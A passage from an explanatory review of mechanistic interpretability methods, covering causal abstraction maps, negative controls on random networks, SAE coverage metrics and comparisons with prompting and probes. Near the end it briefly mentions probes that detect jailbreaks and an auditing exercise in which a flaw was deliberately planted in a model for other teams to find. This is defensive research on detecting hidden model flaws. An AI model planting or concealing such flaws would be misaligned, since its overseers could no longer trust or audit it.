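The proof relies on the fact that φ can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Since each activation belongs to only one input, a sufficiently complicated φ can identify the input, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in one entry. When a researcher replaces this entry, the inverse of φ turns the altered list back into an activation. Some activation produces the answer the algorithm predicts, so one can choose a φ whose inverse returns that activation.

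Suppose a network calculates 2 × (3 + 5) as 2 × 3 + 2 × 5 and never adds 3 and 5. A suitable φ can still recover the prompt from the activation, add 3 and 5 itself, and store 8. If the researcher replaces 8 with 3, the inverse of φ gives an activation that makes the network output 6, so the network passes the test for an inner sum even though it never computes that sum.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such a φ by training, since a proof that one exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. They used reversible neural networks of different sizes as φ. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% when φ was applied to networks with random weights.

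They then tested the Pythia language models on the indirect object task. The algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the names, and used it to choose the answer. With an eight-layer φ, the accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model was close to perfect throughout training and even before it began. The model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the method must have come from φ. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that can do the task.

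In practice, φ had limits. One algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, never got far above 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to φ being too small.

### Constraining the map or testing it on new cases

One response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached a perfect score only by the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they too may account for part of the score. And allowing only linear maps would miss variables that a network stores in other ways, as small recurrent networks do with their onion representations. Sutter and colleagues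 call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They accept the theorem's consequence that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can match to it. The match gives a kind of control, since it specifies how to intervene on the network to get each result the algorithm predicts. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases nobody has examined.

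Their example is a child who can do the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really judges each pair and then compares the judgments, the child should also manage a new version with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If the child fails, that algorithm was the wrong explanation, however well it fitted the earlier answers. Similarly, a map that has merely learned its training cases should fail on new ones, and Sutter and colleagues found low accuracy when they trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another.

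Testing on new cases is therefore a good defence against an overly powerful φ, but a task such as XOR has so few inputs that training can use them all, leaving none for a test. Testing on new cases also doesn't protect against dormant pathways. The MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found passed both of the proposed restrictions, since it was linear and they measured its effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. They exposed the problem by checking how the patch worked, which meant removing the part that later layers ignore.

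### Stating the assumptions

Since no single test covers every assumption, Lin and Liu want researchers to say which ones they rely on. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state what would have to be true for their data to support it. Their rule has five parts:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
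2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what would be left of their conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

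A causal claim about the indirect object circuit assumes, among other things, that the circuit contains every pathway that matters, that patching activates no parallel pathways, and that the logit difference is the right measure.

Lin and Liu found no section of this kind in either of their audits, which covered 10 and 30 papers. Their other results depend more on the coders' judgment. In the larger audit, the two coders agreed about only 57% of the papers when judging whether the assumptions were disclosed. Cohen's kappa for this judgment was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper used a score in place of an identification assumption. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers did so, depending on how the disagreements were resolved. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but the coders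 may equally have disagreed because they worked from abstracts.

They also describe some individual papers incorrectly. They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, which is nearly the opposite of what Makelov and colleagues argue. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, although the circuit has 26, and criticise them for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only a year later. They also record no test that could have counted against the circuit, although Wang and colleagues searched for failures of completeness and reported large ones. These mistakes don't affect the finding that the ten papers lack a dedicated section, which requires little interpretation, but they are a reason to give less weight to the audit's other codes.

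Lin and Liu consider the objection that mechanistic interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that other researchers can describe what they built and how well it works. Fact editing shows why this distinction is useful. An engineer who only wants the model to say "Rome" can use an edit that opens a dormant pathway, without assuming anything about where the fact is stored. But if the engineer concludes that the edited layer held the fact, and deletes other facts by removing that layer's contribution, they are relying on a causal claim that the successful edit does not support.

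## Whether the methods find structure in random networks

Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of an MLP block in GPT-2 with random numbers and could still find a direction that changed the model's answers. This was a negative control, a test in which researchers run a method on something that lacks what they are looking for. If the result is positive anyway, a positive result on the real thing is not evidence that it contains what they are looking for.

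Suppose a method reports meaningful features in 90% of trained networks. If it reports them in 9% of untrained networks, a positive result multiplies the odds that a network has learned something by ten. If the rate in untrained networks is also 90%, a positive result doesn't change those odds.

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran a famous negative control in neuroscience, reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scanned volume into 8,064 voxels (small cubes) and tested each for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain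 cavity.

At that threshold, one test in a thousand gives a false positive, so we expect about eight from 8,064 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of no false positives would be 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or about 0.0003. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster, and a total of 16 is not surprising. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at a threshold that allowed a 25% chance of a false positive somewhere in the scan.

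The study showed that an uncorrected threshold is unsafe when researchers run thousands of tests. It did not show that brain scanning fails or that any particular published result was false. Many neuroscientists already corrected for multiple tests. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found the correction in 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage*, but in only 21% of the studies at one conference poster session.

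### Dead salmons in AI

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI research. It defines a dead salmon as a full analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Some cases are as easy to fix as the original. For example, in a randomly initialized copy of BERT, an early Google language model, some directions correlate weakly with whether a film review is positive, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. Cases are harder to fix when the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. These effects are not noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove them.

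Some saliency maps failed an early control of this kind. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. The maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. The method's maps also still highlighted plausible parts of the image when networks were trained on randomly shuffled labels. Simpler maps, based on the plain gradient, changed substantially in both tests. The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

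A method can also fail a control because the test is flawed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and produced visibly different maps for a random network. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it.

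### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones;
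- the same, but with the trained vectors for tokens left in place; and
- the trained model, with fresh random noise in place of a token's vector every time the token occurred.

They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model labelled each latent in the usual way, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in other passages had activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. In small models, the trained version more clearly outscored the random ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer in 2023, so the scores sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones.

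The near-chance score for noise shows that the labelling method does not find meaning in just anything. Random networks probably score well because text already has structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties, such as which word is present. A random matrix W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the list z has not, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Real layers are nonlinear, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random MLPs also seemed to preserve sparse structure, and sometimes to increase it. The team leaves open which effect explains the results in transformers.

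Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, the number grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, most latents still activated on only one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'serendipitous'" can be accurate in either kind of network, and it can score as highly as a label for an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs learn anything from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

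### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), mainly with Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions. In a third, they let the directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

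The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on label accuracy, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. A factual edit succeeds if, for example, it changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the city's language as French.

However, the best results for labels and editing come from the third baseline, which can learn a lot. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that stays at 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any target. When the directions could not move at all, the SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and its editing score was 0.57–0.62 instead of 0.72–0.74. Only in concept detection did fixed random directions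 match the trained SAE, at 0.70 in one comparison. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the usual scores barely separate a well-learned dictionary from a partly learned one, but weaker evidence that a random dictionary does equally well.

Artificial data let researchers check directly whether an SAE recovers the true features, because they know what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues built activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one per feature. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered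 three of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

This is a hard test because the compressed-sensing estimate, k log(n/k), gives about 20 × 5.1 = 102 dimensions, and only 100 were available. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features were recoverable in the simpler case, so reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an SAE had found them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in larger artificial datasets with correlated, hierarchical features. One SAE design improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

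The benchmarks need controls too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes tests with deliberately broken SAEs and with an "oracle" that has the correct features by construction. A sound benchmark should rank the oracle far above the broken SAEs. Without a positive control like the oracle, researchers can't tell whether a low score reflects a bad SAE or a bad benchmark.

### Neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

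A trained network can also give misleading results. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret single entries in BERT's final activation, which they called neurons. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in text from Quora, to events with dates in text from Wikipedia, and to people taking things out of bags and pockets in text from novels.

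Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random.

| How the researchers chose the sentences | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in few of the random sets, so they did not see patterns everywhere. But random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a special unit. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

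Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to lie close together and have something in common, but they form a different cluster in each collection.

Some meanings did carry over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Of the neuron-word pairs with a steady trend in both collections, about 80% trended in the same direction. If the trends were unrelated, we would expect about half to match.

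### Why this happens

The simplest cause is the number of candidates. If each of 73,728 latents guessed at random whether 100 texts were about sport, the best would be right about 71 times. A new set of texts would expose it. Another remedy is to compare the best result with the best results from shuffled data, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) illustrates. The largest difference in a latent's average activation between two groups of prompts was 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the prompts' labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55. The p-value is

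p = (1 + number of control results at least as large as the real one) / (number of controls + 1)

which here is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Flexible search is a separate problem, because a sufficiently powerful method can create the structure it appears to find. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, for example, could match an algorithm to an untrained model. Testing on held-out cases helps with this problem, but not when the structure is already in the text, because new text has the same structure. Only a comparison with another network or another direction can show how much the text contributes.

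People and language models also write labels after seeing the examples, and ten sentences usually have something in common. The 14% figure for random sentences suggests that these chance similarities were a minor cause in BERT, but they may matter more when the labeller expects to find a pattern.

### Which claims survive a failed control

A failed control rules out only the claims that depend on the difference it tested.

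| A finding is no stronger than with… | It therefore doesn't support the claim that… |
|---|---|
| shuffled labels | the activations carry information about the concept |
| an untrained network | training produced the structure |
| random directions in the same network | this neuron or latent is a special unit |
| an SAE with random parts | the score depends on what those parts learned |

A first-level claim, that a concept is decodable, therefore still holds if a probe does equally well on an untrained network, because the information was in the input and the network did not destroy it. Similarly, a random network can hold real structure, and an SAE that finds it has not made an error. But the presence of a concept does not show that the model learned to represent it.

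*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments that each compare a trained network with 100 randomized ones. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of trained BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than in the random networks. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might still find a significant difference. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than in the random networks only in the middle layers.

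The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, which fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The model's layers therefore do learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

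A control that is too weak can make almost any finding look solid. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks that solve equations from physics, whose activations vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values destroys this smoothness, so every smooth concept passes a shuffling test. The paper instead requires each result to exceed the 95th percentile of results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which tests 141 hypotheses about models of biological data, calls the choice of control one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest test requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of control.

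Defenders of the field can reply that careful researchers already use such controls. Geiger and others compared distributed alignment search with random baselines in the 2023 paper that introduced it, and later papers on the method did the same. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines in their study of neurons, which is the comparison needed in light of the BERT result. It would therefore be wrong to say that the field ignores controls. But a study that reports only a high label score still needs one, because Heap and colleagues showed how high that score can be without any training.

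### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would specify which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

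where D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers would report this error, their uncertainty about it, and how the result compares with stated alternatives.

Suppose a researcher asks whether a model has learned to represent the sentiment of film reviews. The researcher uses linear probes as candidate explanations, asks each probe whether particular reviews are positive, and measures error as the share of wrong answers. On 1,000 new reviews, the best probe is right 82% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model seems to have learned a lot.

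The alternative explanation is that the words alone make sentiment decodable, even without training. To test this, the researcher repeats the whole procedure on 20 untrained copies of the model. They average 77%, and the best reaches 80%. The p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is some evidence that training helped, but the estimated gain from training is 5 points, not 32. If one of the untrained copies had reached 82%, the p-value would have been 2/21, or 0.095.

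More data would narrow the margin of error, but it would not help a researcher choose between explanations that fit equally well. For example, two circuits might each contain one of two redundant mechanisms, A and B. A researcher who has tested only faithfulness should report that A, B or both would explain the behaviour. Intervening on the mechanisms can show which explanation is right. Suppose A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. If the researcher forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 on the same input rules out the circuit containing only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

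Under the proposal, exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, would not need these tests. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but the choice would be visible. The tests often take little computation, because 20 controls are enough for a p-value below 0.05 and some controls, such as randomly rotating the activations, need no retraining of the model. Beating a fully random network is an easy test to pass, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Comparison with a partly trained copy of the same model is a harder test, and more useful for claims about what the model learned late in training.

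## How much of a model is explained, and whether the explanation beats simpler tools

Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation reproduces. An explanation may have very low coverage even if it beats every random control. High coverage doesn't guarantee usefulness either, since the explanation may not help someone do a job better than a simpler method would, such as a prompt or a linear probe.

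### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

To test an SAE's coverage, researchers usually replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, let the rest of the model run, and measure how much the loss rises. Many papers then convert the result into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, calls this measure misleading, and a commenter there gives an example. If L₀ is 13, L_SAE is 3 and L is 2, the SAE recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss. But when the loss rises from 2 to 3, the probability the model typically gives the right token falls from about 13.5% to 5%. The score is high only because zeroing the whole residual stream halfway through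 a model destroys the model's performance, and almost any reconstruction does better.

Bushnaq prefers to ask how much training compute would produce a model as bad as the one with the SAE inserted. Scaling laws make the conversion possible. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study implies that, for models with the best balance of size and data, the loss is roughly 1.69 + k/C^0.154, where C is the training compute, k is a constant and 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. It follows that

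C_SAE / C = ((L − 1.69) / (L_SAE − 1.69))^6.5

If an SAE raises a model's loss from 2 to 2.1 and the baseline loss L₀ is 13, the SAE recovers 99% of the loss. But the loss above the irreducible 1.69 has grown from 0.31 to 0.41. Since (0.31/0.41)^6.5 is about 0.16, the model now performs like one trained with about a sixth of the compute. For the SAE in the commenter's example, the fraction is below one ten-thousandth.

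The best result Bushnaq knew of came from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in 2024. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Bushnaq guessed that this fraction would be between 0.01 and 0.1 for most SAEs, though he found most papers' figures hard to convert to this measure. The GPT-4 figure is two years old and covers only one SAE at one layer. Tracing circuits through SAE latents requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which may degrade the model further.

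When Tigges and colleagues zeroed 92.2% of the neurons they tested, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 and the Chinchilla scaling curve applied, that increase would be equivalent to training with about two-thirds less compute.

Equivalent compute also has weaknesses. The right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, and an average loss doesn't show which abilities the model has lost. One commenter suggested testing models with and without an SAE on exam questions in each subject. Bushnaq thinks researchers should talk to the degraded model to learn how it is worse. He also points out that a perfect score would not be enough to show that the model has been explained, since the network's own neurons reconstruct its activations exactly.

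### Full reconstruction with features missing

Bushnaq also argues that reconstruction is the wrong thing to measure. In the example, a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, and the 50 directions spanning it stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a particular combination of these attributes. Some later parts of the model read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the "size" direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

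The model uses both the animal and the attribute features, but no dictionary can contain both with their proper values. The animal vectors, each scaled by its feature's value, already sum to the activation. The scaled attribute vectors do too, so a dictionary with both would give twice the activation. An SAE that learns only the animals can therefore reconstruct the activation fully, but a circuit that reads "size" will appear as a thousand small connections to different animals.

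A commenter objected that the animals in this example are not real features, because the model can represent an elephant only through its attributes. That would make "elephant" a mere combination of more basic units, like the "blue square" latent. Bushnaq replied that some combinations are special because the model has circuits that detect them, and that describing those circuits in terms of attributes would be about as hopeless as describing them in terms of neurons. He expects this to be common in language models but has not measured how common. If he is right, even an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly could leave out many of the variables a model uses.

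### A quarter of the prompts

Researchers at Anthropic have directly estimated the coverage of their circuit-tracing method. The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a block's output from its input. The researchers then graph which latents influenced which others on a single prompt. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

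*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Few groups publish a failure rate, so the estimate is valuable, but it is hard to compare with other results. The researchers chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so another group with harder prompts or higher standards might have reported success on only a twentieth of them. The figure also affects how we read the published examples, which come from the successful quarter.

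### What "less than 0.01%" could mean

Jacob Hilton's estimate for whole models is far lower. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The news summary includes no calculation, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model is understood.

The share of a model that has been explained depends on the measure, so different figures could all be true of the same model. One measure is the share of circuits traced. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, so researchers who had traced a hundred out of a million would have covered 0.01%. Another is the share of neurons understood, and Cammarata writes that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. A third is equivalent compute, by which the GPT-4 SAE covered 10%.

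Hilton's own research suggests a much stricter standard. The talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposed that researchers who understand a network should be able to estimate its loss by reasoning from its weights, without running it on any sample inputs. Their estimate should be at least as accurate as one from sampling with the same amount of computation.

Suppose a small network has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and gets 1% of lists wrong. Anyone can estimate the error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points by running the network on 10,000 random lists, without knowing how it works. Someone who knows which arrangements of numbers cause the mistakes can instead calculate how often those arrangements occur. If that calculation is less accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, their account of the network is missing something.

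Even tiny networks often fail this test. *AlgZoo*, a collection from Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried hard to understand one with 432 and did not succeed. *AlgZoo* mentions earlier attempts to fully understand models for tasks such as modular addition, but concludes that the field is not close to fully understanding models in this sense. It attributes this partly to confusion about what "full understanding" means.

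Hilton and Cammarata therefore disagree less about the facts than their percentages suggest. A short description can be right about when a neuron is active, and even predict its values fairly well, without being enough to calculate the whole network's loss from its weights. But readers are likely to take "most neurons" to mean most of the model, and by Hilton's standard the difference between the two can be large.

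### A demonstration without a baseline

Low coverage would matter less if partial explanations were useful, and for a time one demonstration seemed to show that they were. In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a strengthened "Golden Gate Bridge" latent. It brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations, and when asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

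The result is good evidence at the second level, because changing one latent out of millions changed the model's behaviour in the way its label predicted. It did not show that SAEs are a good way to steer a model. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of annotated song lyrics by one of the researchers behind a later steering benchmark, points out that the original work did not compare the method with strong baselines. The obvious baseline is a prompt telling the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

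According to *Methodological disaster zone*, the demonstration nevertheless led the whole field to adopt SAEs as its main tool. Its author had complained in August 2024 that no record of empirical successes justified this choice.

### SAEs against prompts and probes

Three sets of experiments in early 2025 supplied the missing comparisons.

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

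score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that gets 2 for fluency, 2 for relevance and 1 for including the concept scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. This prevents a method from scoring well by repeating a concept word such as "baseball" and ignoring the question.

In tests on two Gemma 2 models, prompting averaged about 0.89. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, scored about 0.6, difference of means about 0.24 and SAE latents about 0.17. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, measured as the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Difference of means scored about 0.94 and SAE latents about 0.70.

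These results are bad for SAEs, and the choice of concepts did not put SAEs at a disadvantage, since the concepts came from a list of SAE labels. But a low score can mean either that the latent is poor or that its label is wrong. The steering results are also discouraging for other methods that work on activations. Difference of means did only slightly better than SAEs, and none of these methods matched prompting.

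In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and also worked on similar new requests, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

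The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the SAE was less useful for this task partly because its reconstructions left out some information about harmful intent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, under four conditions in which SAEs ought to help. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe built from a few of them should do well when labelled examples are scarce, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but with so many datasets, occasional wins are weak evidence that SAEs help.

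They therefore compared two toolkits. One contained only standard methods such as logistic regression, and the other contained the same methods plus SAE probes. From each toolkit, they chose a method using the training data and then tested it on new data. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. This is a fair test of usefulness because it measures what a practitioner would gain by adding SAEs to the standard methods.

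Cost also counts against SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone* estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope, DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, would cost $210,000–350,000 in computing for training alone. That estimate covers the whole collection, which other researchers can download for free. A linear probe is cheap to train, but someone has to label examples of each concept first.

### The reply on steering

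In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They made new labels using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each SAE latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the best 50 latent-tag pairs from each site. They also chose a steering strength for each latent separately.

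Steering with these latents matched the LoRA score from *AxBench* at several of the 11 sites. Steering with 100 randomly chosen latents and their published labels scored about as low as *AxBench* had reported, so much of the earlier failure came from the labels and the choice of latents. The filter for effects on the output mattered little. Latents chosen mainly for what they respond to also had the expected effects when strengthened, which is encouraging for anyone who uses SAEs to interpret a model.

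The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. In *AxBench*, each method has to produce a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent. The new concepts also seem to be easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher on them, but its score comes from the original concepts. Because the new method depends on tagged posts, it loses the SAE's main advantage of needing no labels. Anyone with the same posts could compute a difference of means for each tag, which is the most important simple baseline for the SAE to beat.

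Steering with latents still scored below prompting overall. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting will be hard to match, because models are trained to follow prompts. They describe steering as a kind of "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, for checking that a latent's label is right.

### The reply on discovery

Another defence is that the comparisons with baselines tested SAEs on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues (2025) make this argument in a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Unlike prompts and probes, an SAE doesn't need someone to name the concept first, so it might reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Tests in which the experimenter supplies the concept don't measure this.

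The best evidence comes from related work by some of the same researchers, who used SAEs to suggest, for example, what makes people click on a headline. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts, picked the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, some of which used far more computation. SAEs therefore outperform competing methods on at least one task, explaining patterns in a collection of texts. But a latent can be useful for that task whether or not any network uses it as a unit.

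Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs on tasks close to discovery, namely finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns in datasets. SAE latents at first seemed good at this, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that nobody has shown that an SAE reliably finds the most important concepts. If a concept is missing from an SAE's latents, the researcher has to train another SAE to tell whether the model lacks the concept or the first SAE missed it.

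The argument from discovery is sound but incomplete, because discovery methods also need to be compared with baselines. A researcher could hide several unusual behaviours in a model and give two teams the same time and access to find them. One team would use SAEs, while the other would question the model and read its training data.

Anthropic came close to this in an exercise that Amodei describes. One team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, and four others tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth was the only one that had neither the model's weights nor its training data. The exercise shows that these tools can contribute to an audit, but not that the successful teams would have failed without them.

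### Analysis that improved models

Some sceptics argue more broadly that interpretability has contributed nothing to AI progress. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds with cases in which studying a network's internals led to a better network.

In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to visualise what the layers of an image classifier respond to. They applied it to the leading network of the time and found that the first layer's filters were too coarse and moved across the picture in steps that were too large. Making the filters and steps smaller improved the network's accuracy. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, a rival to the transformer, because it identified a kind of copying that existing ones did badly. Researchers also found that vision transformers were using unimportant patches of the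 picture as scratch space. Adding extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, improved performance.

These examples meet the test of usefulness because each new design could be compared with the old one. They aren't evidence that SAEs are useful, since none of them used SAEs. They also didn't require high coverage, as Zeiler and Fergus could fix the first layer without understanding the rest of the network.

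Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, including the work that led to better ways of representing token positions in transformers. This is close to the broadest sense of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. With such a broad definition, it is hard to deny that interpretability improves models, but that claim is weaker evidence that any particular method works.

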